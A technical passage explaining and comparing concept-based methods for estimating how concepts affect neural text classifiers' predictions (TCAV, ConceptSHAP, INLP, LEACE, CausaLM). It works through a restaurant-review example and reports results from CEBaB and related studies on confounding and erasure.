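Here a(x) is the activation vector of input x, and hₖ is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score for class k. This score is a logit, the number that the network later converts into a probability. The gradient ∇hₖ lists the score's sensitivity to each activation. The TCAV score in step 5 keeps only the sign of S:

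TCAV = (number of class-k inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k inputs)

A score near 1 means the concept pushes nearly all inputs towards the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Any two sets of images produce some vector, even if the concept is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and reject a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

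The TCAV paper tested the method on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. Four networks were trained on these photographs with different caption error rates, so each could rely on the picture, the caption or both. The networks' accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much they used the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched it. This is good evidence that TCAV can identify which of two concepts matters more. However, the score only counts how often a concept raises the prediction for a class, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

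### The same estimate for every change

Abraham and colleagues needed an estimate for a single review, so they dropped the count. Their version calculates the derivative for each class and applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They added tanh because derivatives of logits can have any size, while the effects in CEBaB are differences between probabilities, which always lie in that range.

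Because TCAV does not use a target value, it cannot distinguish between two changes with opposite effects. Suppose a review does not mention noise. One edit adds praise for the quiet room, and another adds a complaint about the noise. These should push the predicted rating in opposite directions, but TCAV returns the same vector for both. If the measured effects are exact opposites, one cosine distance is 1 − cos θ and the other is 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between the estimate and the first effect. Whatever the estimate is, the two distances average 1, the score of a random guess.

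The training labels make this worse. Abraham and colleagues trained each separator to distinguish texts that mention a concept, whether positively or negatively, from texts that do not, so praise for the food and complaints about it are on the same side of the boundary. CEBaB has 5,726 texts that are positive about food and 5,526 that are negative, so the resulting direction probably reflects whether a review discusses food more than whether the food was good.

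Kim and colleagues describe a variant that could help, the relative concept vector. It comes from a classifier trained to distinguish examples of one concept from examples of another, such as brown hair from black hair. Training one classifier to separate negative from positive reviews, and another to separate negative reviews from reviews that don't mention the concept, would give a different direction for each change. The user would then have to supply c and c′, as with CONEXP.

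### Completeness and Shapley values

TCAV tests concepts one at a time. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), the researchers point out that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still be insufficient to explain the predictions. They proposed measuring how much of the model's accuracy a set of concepts can recover. Multiplying a text's activations by each concept vector gives one number per concept. A small network, g, tries to rebuild the full activations from these numbers, and the rest of the explained model makes a prediction from the result. The completeness of a set S of concepts is

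η(S) = (accuracy using S − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of random guessing)

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness of the whole set among its members. It considers every order in which the concepts could join the set, and averages the increase in completeness when concept i joins:

sᵢ = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! × [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and m is the number of concepts. For food and service, it reduces to two terms:

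s(food) = ½ [ η(food) − η(none) ] + ½ [ η(food, service) − η(service) ]

Suppose that a classifier labels each of the 100 reviews, in which good food and good service usually go together, as positive when its output is above 0.5, and that these labels are always right. The outputs are 0.9 and 0.6 with good food, and 0.4 and 0.1 with bad food, so the label depends on food alone.

| Concepts available | Accuracy | Completeness |
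|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| Food | 100% | 1 |
| Service | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both | 100% | 1 |

Food receives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7, and service receives ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3. Service gets credit because it predicts the food, even though changing the service never changes the label. If each combination of food and service had 25 reviews, service alone would do no better than guessing, so food would receive 1 and service 0. Shapley values guarantee a share of zero for a concept that adds nothing to any set, but a correlated concept adds something when it is the only one available.

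ConceptSHAP has an advantage over TCAV when concepts interact. If a classifier outputs "positive" when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, neither concept is informative alone, but together they determine the output. ConceptSHAP gives each a share of 0.5. TCAV could miss both, because adding a concept raises the score for some inputs and lowers it for others.

An experiment by Yeh and colleagues on film reviews shows that a concept's ConceptSHAP share does not measure its effect on predictions. Their method automatically found four concepts in a sentiment classifier, two of them negative. Adding five phrases typical of the first negative concept to each test review lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103. Adding phrases typical of the second lowered it only to 0.364, although the second concept had the larger share (0.306 against 0.280). Yeh and colleagues suggest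 that the second concept helps to detect mildly negative reviews that the first misses.

### ConceptSHAP for a single review

Accuracy is measured over many predictions, so it can't describe an effect on one review. Abraham and colleagues replaced it with the class probabilities that the model outputs for the review's rebuilt activations. They also replaced the automatically discovered concepts with the four labelled ones, using vectors trained as for TCAV. The completeness of these four vectors was above 0.9 for every explained model, so they retain most of what the models need to predict the rating. However, each vector may also contain information about things other than the concept it is named after.

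In the example of the 100 reviews, assume that g can do no better than predict the average output for reviews with the same known concepts. For a review with good food and good service, that average is 0.50 when neither concept is known, 0.84 when only food is known, 0.80 when only service is known and 0.90 when both are known. Food's adapted share is ½ × 0.34 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.22, and service's is 0.18. The shares add up to 0.40, the difference between this review's output and the average over all 100 reviews.

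Making the food bad would change the output by −0.50. The share of 0.22 has the wrong sign because it describes how the current food sets the review apart from an average one, and the formula has no target value to correct this. The correlation between food and service also distorts the sizes of the shares, which would be 0.25 and 0.15 if the two were unrelated. The missing target value may help explain why neither TCAV nor ConceptSHAP predicted the direction of effects better than chance on CEBaB.

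### How a direction absorbs a confounder

Suppose the explained model's activations for each of the 100 reviews consist of just two numbers, one for food and one for service, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The average is (1, 0.8) for reviews with good food and (0, 0.2) for reviews with bad food. The simplest concept vector is the difference between these averages, (1, 0.6). Moving along it changes the output by

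0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68

This 0.68 is the same as CONEXP's biased estimate, while the true effect of food is 0.5. The two estimates always agree when the output is a linear function of the activations, because moving from one group's average activations to the other's changes the output by the difference between the groups' average outputs, so access to the weights doesn't remove the confounding here.

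A fitted separator can avoid it. The boundary that leaves the widest gap between reviews with good and bad food runs halfway between them in the food coordinate, so its perpendicular is (1, 0), which gives the correct 0.5. Like back-door adjustment, this depends on the 20 reviews in which food and service disagree. It also depends on how clearly the model represents food. The next table shows what happens when random noise is added to the food coordinate and a separator is fitted by least squares to a large sample with the same proportions. Each direction is scaled so that its food component is 1.

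| Standard deviation of the noise | Separator's direction | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.15) | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | (1, 0.60) | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.94) | 0.78 |

When the food coordinate is unreliable, the separator uses service as extra evidence about the food. This improves its classifications but biases the estimated effect. In the last row, the separator does worse than the difference in averages, which remains at 0.68. A strong penalty on large weights also pulls the separator back towards (1, 0.6). The separator therefore avoids confounding only if the model represents the concept clearly, the penalty is weak, and the labelled texts include enough cases where the concepts disagree.

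Many researchers now prefer the difference in averages for other reasons. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a baseline because separators tend to pick up noise and features unrelated to the concept. However, the difference in averages includes all of the confounding. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such a vector mixes a confounder with the causal concepts unless all the training examples come from the same class. Using a single class suits artifacts in images, such as a watermark that is more common in one class. For restaurant reviews, the class is the star rating, which is a collider, so holding it fixed would create a new bias. Comparing reviews with the same service would work better, and this comparison gives (1, 0) in the example.

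### Entangled and unstable vectors

Experiments on image models confirm that correlated concepts get similar vectors. Erogullari and colleagues trained vectors for 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, in which neckties and moustaches often occur together. When they added the necktie vector to the internal representation of an image generator, some of the generated faces also gained a moustache or glasses. They then trained all the vectors jointly, with a penalty on any two that were not perpendicular. The new necktie vector added the tie with much less effect on other features, and the new vectors detected their concepts nearly as well as the original ones.

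In the restaurant example, the vectors for food and service are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The closest perpendicular pair points along (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is correct because the model in this example stores the two concepts at right angles. But if a sentiment classifier represents good food and good service partly along a shared "good restaurant" direction, making their vectors perpendicular would misrepresent the model.

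Correlation can even make a concept seem important to a model that never learned it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, then added the artifact to the images used for the audit. They made it increasingly common in melanoma images, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. When measured with a linear classifier on the activations, the artifact's share of the total importance reached 12%. Scores from concept vectors were also high and varied irregularly as the correlation changed.

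Their own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome at once, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artifact. In simulations with known answers, raising the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 increased the importance assigned to the irrelevant ones 8- to 12-fold with the linear classifier, but at most 1.2-fold with ICON. ICON measures shares of variation, so estimating how a prediction changes would take a further step.

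Results also depend on the choice of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that a vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed the pattern on images, tables, text and multimodal data. The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way, and they warn that an analyst could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

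Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the problem to counting signs. If a concept has no real influence, its derivative might be 0.001 with one sample and −0.001 with another. This tiny difference changes whether an input counts as 1 or 0. More data makes the derivative more precise without making its sign more predictable. They replace the sign count with a smooth curve, so that a derivative near zero counts as about 0.5. CEBaB's version of TCAV already avoids this problem, because tanh is smooth and the derivative's variance also falls as 1/N. More examples do not remove confounding, however, so the estimate still converges on a biased value.

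### When moving along a direction changes the output

A concept vector can identify a concept accurately and still have little influence on a language model. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 50 concepts such as expressions of trust. They measured a concept's expression as the total probability of words associated with it. For a small step along a direction, the change in this probability is approximately a product of three factors:

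- Capacity is how strongly the step affects the model's output scores in general.
- Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can change in the current context. It is low if the concept's words are very unlikely or already almost certain.
- Alignment is how well the changes in scores favour the concept's words over others.

The researchers added concept vectors, calculated as differences in averages, to the activations for 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making the concept's words less likely.

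Responsiveness exposes a weakness in CEBaB's use of tanh. The standard way to turn small changes in logits into changes in probability is

change in pₖ ≈ pₖ × (dₖ − d̄)

where pₖ is the current probability of class k, dₖ is TCAV's derivative for that class, and d̄ is the average derivative weighted by the probabilities. Take derivatives of (1, 0, −1) for positive, neutral and negative. If the current probabilities are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the formula gives (0.30, 0.05, −0.35). If the classifier is already confident, with (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it gives about (0.03, −0.01, −0.02). The tanh version returns (0.76, 0, −0.76) both times, because it ignores the current probabilities. Even the better formula is reliable only for small steps, whereas turning a rude waiter into a friendly one may move the activations a long way.

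One direction may also not be enough to represent a concept. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that most increased each concept's probability in each of several contexts. For most of the models, the best directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction taken from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. These results concern the next words a model generates, but a classifier with five possible ratings may behave more consistently.

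Shafran and Geva also trained linear classifiers that could use only high-capacity directions. Adding these classifiers' vectors steered the models' text 17% to 118% more effectively than adding ordinary classifier vectors, depending on the model. Median accuracy at detecting the concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Plain differences in averages are the directions most directly exposed to confounding, but they often steered about as well as the new vectors.

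## Erasing a concept from the representation: INLP and LEACE

TCAV measures how the output responds to a small step along a concept's direction. Erasure methods instead remove the concept from a text's activation vector, run the rest of the explained model on the altered vector, and compare the two outputs:

Estimated effect = output after erasure − output before erasure

The altered vector is a counterfactual representation. INLP and LEACE both construct it with linear operations but differ in how they determine what to remove.

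### How INLP works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed INLP to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. It takes these steps:

1. Collect the activation vectors of labelled texts, and train a linear classifier to predict the concept from them.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, which consists of all the vectors that its weights map to zero.
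3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and project again.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

For a concept with two values, the classifier has a single weight vector w, and the projection is

Px = x − (w · x / w · w) w

To apply this to the 100 restaurant reviews, let the activations be one number for food and one for service, now with 1 for good and −1 for bad. The formula f = 0.5 + 0.25 × food + 0.15 × service gives the same four outputs as before. A food value of 0 means the review does not mention the food, so removing good food should change the output by −0.25.

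The separator with the widest gap between good and bad food is w = (1, 0). For a review with good food and good service, x = (1, 1), so w · x = 1 and w · w = 1. The projection gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). The output falls from 0.90 to 0.65, so the estimate is −0.25, which is correct.

INLP then runs a second round. Service still predicts the food correctly in 80% of the reviews, so the second classifier uses service, and the second projection removes it. Every vector is now (0, 0) and every output is 0.5, so the estimate for this review becomes −0.40. A real model has hundreds of dimensions and would not lose everything in two rounds, but INLP would still remove information correlated with the food, because it continues for as long as that information can predict the food.

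In CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds of INLP for each concept, although accuracy had fallen to chance after four or five. The extra rounds may have done harm. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that most of INLP's effects on word vectors occurred after linear classifiers could no longer predict the concept. They proposed mean projection, which removes only the direction between the two groups' averages. One projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

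The training labels could also cause the same problem as for TCAV. If the separator only detects whether a review mentions the food, the projection might not remove the difference between praise and complaints.

### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated training with one formula. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that three conditions are equivalent:

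- No linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss function (a family that includes the usual training losses for classifiers).
- The average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every activation has zero covariance with the concept.

The second condition implies the first because replacing each text's representation with its group's average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If all the averages are identical, the predictor cannot distinguish the groups after this replacement.

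Many transformations meet these conditions, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance between the original and erased vectors, among all transformations that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

The matrix W whitens the centred activations, which means it rescales them so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

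In the restaurant example, the average vector is (1, 0.6) for good food and (−1, −0.6) for bad food. LEACE subtracts the matching average from each review, so a good-food review at (1, 1) becomes (0, 0.4). The mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 1.53 for mean projection and 2 for two rounds of INLP. The next table compares the estimated effects of removing the food concept.

| Review | Correct | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | LEACE |
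|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food, good service | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| Good food, bad service | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| Bad food, good service | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Bad food, bad service | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Belrose and colleagues compared the methods by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Even after INLP, a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. The choice of method also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses this information. Erasing it did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

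The LEACE paper also applies the method to every layer of larger language models in turn, refitting it at each layer because each erasure changes the vectors that reach the next. This raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An earlier method that also meets the guarantee, but makes larger changes, raised the loss to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The apparent importance of a concept can therefore depend heavily on how much else the method removes.

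### Correlated concepts disappear too

LEACE's estimate of 0.34 is exactly half of 0.68, CONEXP's biased estimate for a change from bad to good food. The guarantee itself causes the bias. If service is better on average in the reviews with good food, a linear predictor can use service to predict food, so any method that meets the guarantee must also remove that difference in service. Making the smallest possible change limits damage to unrelated information, but it does not control for confounding.

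Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied this problem for INLP before LEACE appeared. They proved that a separator can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough to separate the texts perfectly. This happens if the correlated feature also separates the texts closest to the boundary.

For example, suppose diners express stronger views about the food when the food and service differ in quality, so that the food value is 2 or −2 in those reviews. Food alone still separates the reviews, but the separator with the widest gap is now (1, 0.5). Removing this direction from (1, 1) gives (1, 1) − 1.2 × (1, 0.5) = (−0.2, 0.4). The output falls to 0.51, so the estimate after one round is −0.39.

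To test INLP in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so that the classifiers did not use it. Erasing the concept should not have affected them. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, with the presence of negation words such as "never" and "nothing" as the concept. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, its accuracy eventually fell to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers, with the author's gender or race as the concept, fell below 60%. An analyst who compared outputs before and after erasure would have wrongly concluded that all three classifiers relied on the concept.

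Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, a classifier detected number words, and the concept was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of the texts, stopping as soon as accuracy dropped left a classifier that depended more on length than the original did. Its predicted probability changed by about 25 percentage points when the researchers changed the sentence length. Projecting along a tilted direction had mixed the two features.

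In the original INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession, to hide gender within professions as well as overall. Training each classifier only on reviews with the same quality of service can control for confounding in the same way. Among reviews with good service, the separator for food is (1, 0), and after one projection nothing left predicts the food. The estimate remains at the correct −0.25. This is back-door adjustment applied to activations, so it also needs enough reviews for each combination of the other concepts. CEBaB's version of INLP does not include this adjustment.

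### Testing whether an erasure was selective

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already recognised that INLP might remove correlated properties. They used it to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words, and added two control tests:

- Remove the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this does as much damage, the damage from INLP is no evidence that the model uses the property.
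- Give the erased property's true label back to the model, and retrain only the later layers. If accuracy does not recover, INLP removed more than the property.

The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words that were visible in its input, which was about 94% before any erasure.

| Property erased | Directions removed | After erasure | After removing random directions | After giving the label back |
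|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

In the last row, a linear classifier could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, so detecting a concept in a representation does not show that the model uses it. The basic part of speech passes both controls, but grammatical relations fail the second, which Elazar and colleagues attribute partly to the large number of directions removed.

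The controls address only part of the criticism by Kumar and colleagues. Random directions show whether the amount removed explains the damage, but they do not target correlated features. Giving the label back can reveal that other features were erased, but it can also fail to detect their loss. Suppose the restaurant classifier must call a review positive when the original output is above 0.5. After two rounds of INLP erase both concepts, returning the food label restores perfect accuracy, because food alone determines which outputs exceed 0.5. The erasure passes the test even though service is gone and every effect estimate is wrong.

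INLP also did poorly in a more recent comparison. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated both controls on three tasks. Removing random directions did more damage than INLP on two of the tasks, but never more than mean projection or LEACE. Giving the label back to the model also recovered more accuracy with either newer method than with INLP on all three tasks. The paper recommends trying mean projection first because it takes less computation, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts.

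### Traces that survive

Linear erasure can remove too much information and still leave the concept recoverable. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

In the restaurant example, LEACE leaves a service value of 0.4 for reviews in which both concepts are good and 1.6 for those with good service only, so the altered vector perfectly separates good food from bad among reviews with good service. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee applies to the whole dataset, not within each class of the task. It also notes that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking when averages are equal. Ranking the 100 erased reviews by service value puts a review with good food above one with bad food in 64% of pairs, compared with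 50% for random ordering.

Such traces can affect an estimate if the rest of the model is non-linear. CEBaB's classifiers end in a small non-linear network, which could use them. Erasing a concept at an earlier layer leaves more non-linear layers that could do so. When Elazar and colleagues erased the basic part of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, classifiers at later layers could recover most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 percentage points lower than normal.

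Retraining the final classifier on the erased vectors can also change the measured effect of erasure. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier predicted their profession correctly. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 after they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. Because retraining changes the model, the difference in outputs no longer describes only the original one. Abraham and colleagues' formula for erasure includes a classifier trained on the altered vectors.

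*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, to hide a concept from non-linear classifiers as well as linear ones. Its guarantee holds under stated conditions on the full population of texts, but real applications have only a sample. On several datasets, the method hid sensitive attributes while losing less useful information than earlier methods.

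*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) keeps LEACE's linear guarantee but also preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. This helps a fair classifier stay accurate but makes the method less suitable for explanation. If the output is a linear function of the activations, erasing the food concept will not change the output's covariance with the star rating, so the method would hide part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

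### Removing a concept and switching it

Because erasure can only remove a concept, it covers just 8 of CEBaB's 24 interventions, the changes from positive or negative to unknown.

Concepts such as gender have no value that means "absent". Removing the signs of gender from a job application does not produce an application from someone of another gender. Toker and colleagues therefore used LEACE only on their disease-detection dataset, where a patient can lack a symptom such as a headache.

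A vector with the concept erased may not represent a text that lacks the concept. LEACE moves each group's average to the average of all texts. If 60% of patients have a headache, that overall average lies 40% of the way from the "headache" average to the "no headache" average. If the model's output is linear in the vector and there is no confounding, the average estimate for removing a headache would be 40% of the true effect. INLP has a similar problem. It sets each vector's component along the classifier's weight vector w to zero, which may not be the value for texts that leave the concept out.

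Some newer methods replace one value of a concept with another. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) tested MiMiC, which transforms the vectors of one group to have the same mean and covariance as another group's. They used it to steer a language model from biographies of men towards biographies of women. They then had the original model continue the openings of random Wikipedia sentences, and worked out what the steered model would have written with the same random choices. The continuations should have stayed nearly the same, but many changed in ways unrelated to gender. Small differences accumulate as a model generates text, so a classifier that makes a single prediction may be less affected. The 2026 autoencoder can also switch values, by reconstructing a vector with a different value of the concept. Switching requires the user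 to supply the target value, which INLP and LEACE do not need.

All these methods need the explained model's weights, but none requires retraining the model. LEACE can also calculate its averages and covariances without storing every vector. Toker and colleagues ran LEACE on their fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen2.5 models, but could not run it on GPT-4o because customers cannot access that model's internal vectors.

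## CausaLM: retraining the language model without the concept

INLP and LEACE alter the vectors of a finished model, whereas Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, retrain the encoder, the part of the model that turns a text into vectors. They continue training a copy of the encoder so that its vectors reveal as little as possible about one concept, then train a new classifier on these vectors and compare its outputs with the original model's. They altered the representation because they considered it infeasible, with the technology of the time, to generate realistic texts that differ in only one concept.

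### Choosing the treated and control concepts

The analyst begins with a causal graph and uses it to choose which concepts to remove and which to keep. The treated concept is the one under study, and control concepts are others that tend to vary with it and also affect the text. The CausaLM paper's running example is a sentiment classifier for news articles. Columnists may use harsher adjectives for politicians they dislike, so a study of the adjectives' effect must control for the politician. In the 100 restaurant reviews, a study of food must control for service.

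The choice is harder when one concept causes another. Feder and colleagues describe clinical notes in which a patient's depression influences the treatment the doctor recommends. The estimated effect of depression includes its effect through the recommendation, like the total effect of gender in the CV example. The recommendation cannot serve as a control, because the vectors cannot retain all information about it while losing all information about the depression that influenced it.

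### Training with two opposing heads

The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the pretrained encoder and attach two small classifiers, called heads. The adversarial head predicts the treated concept, and the control head predicts the control concept.
2. Continue the encoder's original training on the available texts. For BERT, this means filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. At the same time, train both heads, and adjust the encoder so that the control head's predictions improve and the adversarial head's get worse.
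3. Train a new classifier on the resulting vectors for the original task, such as predicting star ratings.
4. Run the original model and the new one on the same text, and subtract one output from the other.

The combined loss for step 2 is

L = L(words) + L(sentences) + L(control) − λ L(treated)

Each L on the right is a prediction loss averaged over the training texts, and lower values mean better predictions. The first two terms are the losses for BERT's original tasks. The number λ sets the weight of the adversarial head.

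Because of the minus sign, the encoder lowers its loss when the adversarial head predicts the concept badly. If the head also minimised this formula, it would learn to give wrong answers, and the concept could stay in the vectors. Gradient reversal prevents this. A layer between the encoder and the head passes the vectors on unchanged but multiplies the training signal that flows back to the encoder by −λ, so the encoder learns to hide the concept while the head keeps learning to detect it.

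The heads can work on single words as well as on whole texts. To remove adjectives, Feder and colleagues hide all of them in a text, along with an equal number of other words, and the adversarial head predicts which of the hidden words are adjectives. The control head labels the other words as nouns, verbs and so on, which helps preserve the rest of the grammar.

In the 100 restaurant reviews, service predicts food correctly 80% of the time. The adversarial head can therefore use service to predict food even after all direct information about food is gone, which is why the control head matters. The next table gives the lowest loss each head can reach, depending on what the vectors retain. Perfect predictions have a loss of 0, and coin-toss predictions have a loss of 0.69.

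| Information retained | L(control) | L(treated) | Total with the control head (λ = 1) | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Service only | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

With the control head, removing food and keeping service gives the lowest total, as intended. Without it, the total is lowest when the encoder removes both, and the estimated effect of food then includes part of the effect of service. In this example, the control head becomes too weak once λ exceeds about 3.6, and removing both concepts again gives the lowest total.

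This protection covers only concepts that the analyst has labelled. An unlabelled confounder such as price also helps to predict the food, so training will tend to remove information about it too. The word-prediction task gives some general protection, since information about price helps to fill in hidden words, but no term in the loss protects price specifically.

Feder and colleagues tested a second control concept in an experiment on review topics. Adding it made little difference to the estimated effect of a film-related topic, which changed from 0.207 to 0.190, from 0.260 to 0.247 and from 0.605 to 0.607 in three versions of the data. These results cannot rule out unlabelled confounders. The comparison also has no version without any control head, so it does not show how much the first control mattered.

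### The average and individual estimators

Let f(x) be the original model's output on text x, and f_CF(x) the output of the new classifier on the retrained encoder's vectors. The paper's estimator is the textual representation-based average treatment effect, TReATE. Over n test texts it is

TReATE = (1 / n) × Σ ‖ f(x) − f_CF(x) ‖₁

The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the original model gives the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the new one gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the text contributes 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, out of a possible maximum of 2.

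TReATE measures how much the concept matters but not which way it pushes the prediction. Abraham and colleagues needed a direction for each review, so they dropped the average and the absolute values. The result is the individual estimator, TReITE:

TReITE(x) = f_CF(x) − f(x)

The estimated effect depends heavily on whether one averages before or after taking absolute values. Suppose that removing adjectives changes the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" by (−0.2, 0.2) in one review and by (0.2, −0.2) in another. Taking absolute values first gives an average effect of 0.4, while averaging first gives zero. The paper's formal definition of TReATE averages first, but the estimator in its experiments takes absolute values first.

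### Experiments with known effects

Feder and colleagues built datasets with counterfactual texts for three concepts:

- For adjectives, they used product and film reviews. A program deleted every word that an automatic tagger had marked as an adjective, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table".
- For gender, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, each expressing a mood such as joy or anger. They swapped the names and pronouns, turning "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" into the same sentence about Dan.
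- For race, they used the same sentences and replaced names common among European Americans with names common among African Americans, or the reverse. Sara became Nia, for example.

The deletions sometimes produce ungrammatical sentences, while the swaps are precise but the sentences are artificial.

Each dataset has three versions, called Balanced, Gentle and Aggressive, in which the concept is increasingly correlated with the correct label. For adjectives, the correlations are 0.06, 0.40 and 0.76. The researchers created them by discarding negative reviews with many adjectives and, in the Aggressive version, positive reviews with few. For gender and race, the correlations are close to 0, 0.07 and 0.24.

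The true effect is the average absolute change in the original model's output between a text and its counterfactual. The table compares it with the estimates.

| Concept and version | True effect | CausaLM | CONEXP | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives, Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives, Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
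| Gender, Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are within 0.04 of the true effect in all nine cases, and they clearly separate large effects from small ones. An auditor using the method would have learned that the Aggressive classifier relied heavily on race and that the Balanced one barely used it. The estimates are less precise for small effects, and in the Balanced version the estimate for race is more than three times the true value. The confidence intervals for the estimate and the true effect overlap in only three of the nine cases.

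In the Balanced version, neither gender nor race is related to the correct mood, yet gender affects the classifier six times as much as race does. Feder and colleagues conclude that BERT already contained information about gender that affects its later decisions.

### How fair the comparisons with the baselines were

CONEXP was far too low for adjectives, probably more because opposite effects canceled out than because of confounding. Deleting "lovely" makes a review less positive, while deleting "awful" makes it less negative. CONEXP averages the outputs of each group of texts before taking absolute values, so these effects offset each other. The true effect and TReATE avoid this by taking absolute values for each text before averaging. Even without confounding, CONEXP could therefore have been close to zero.

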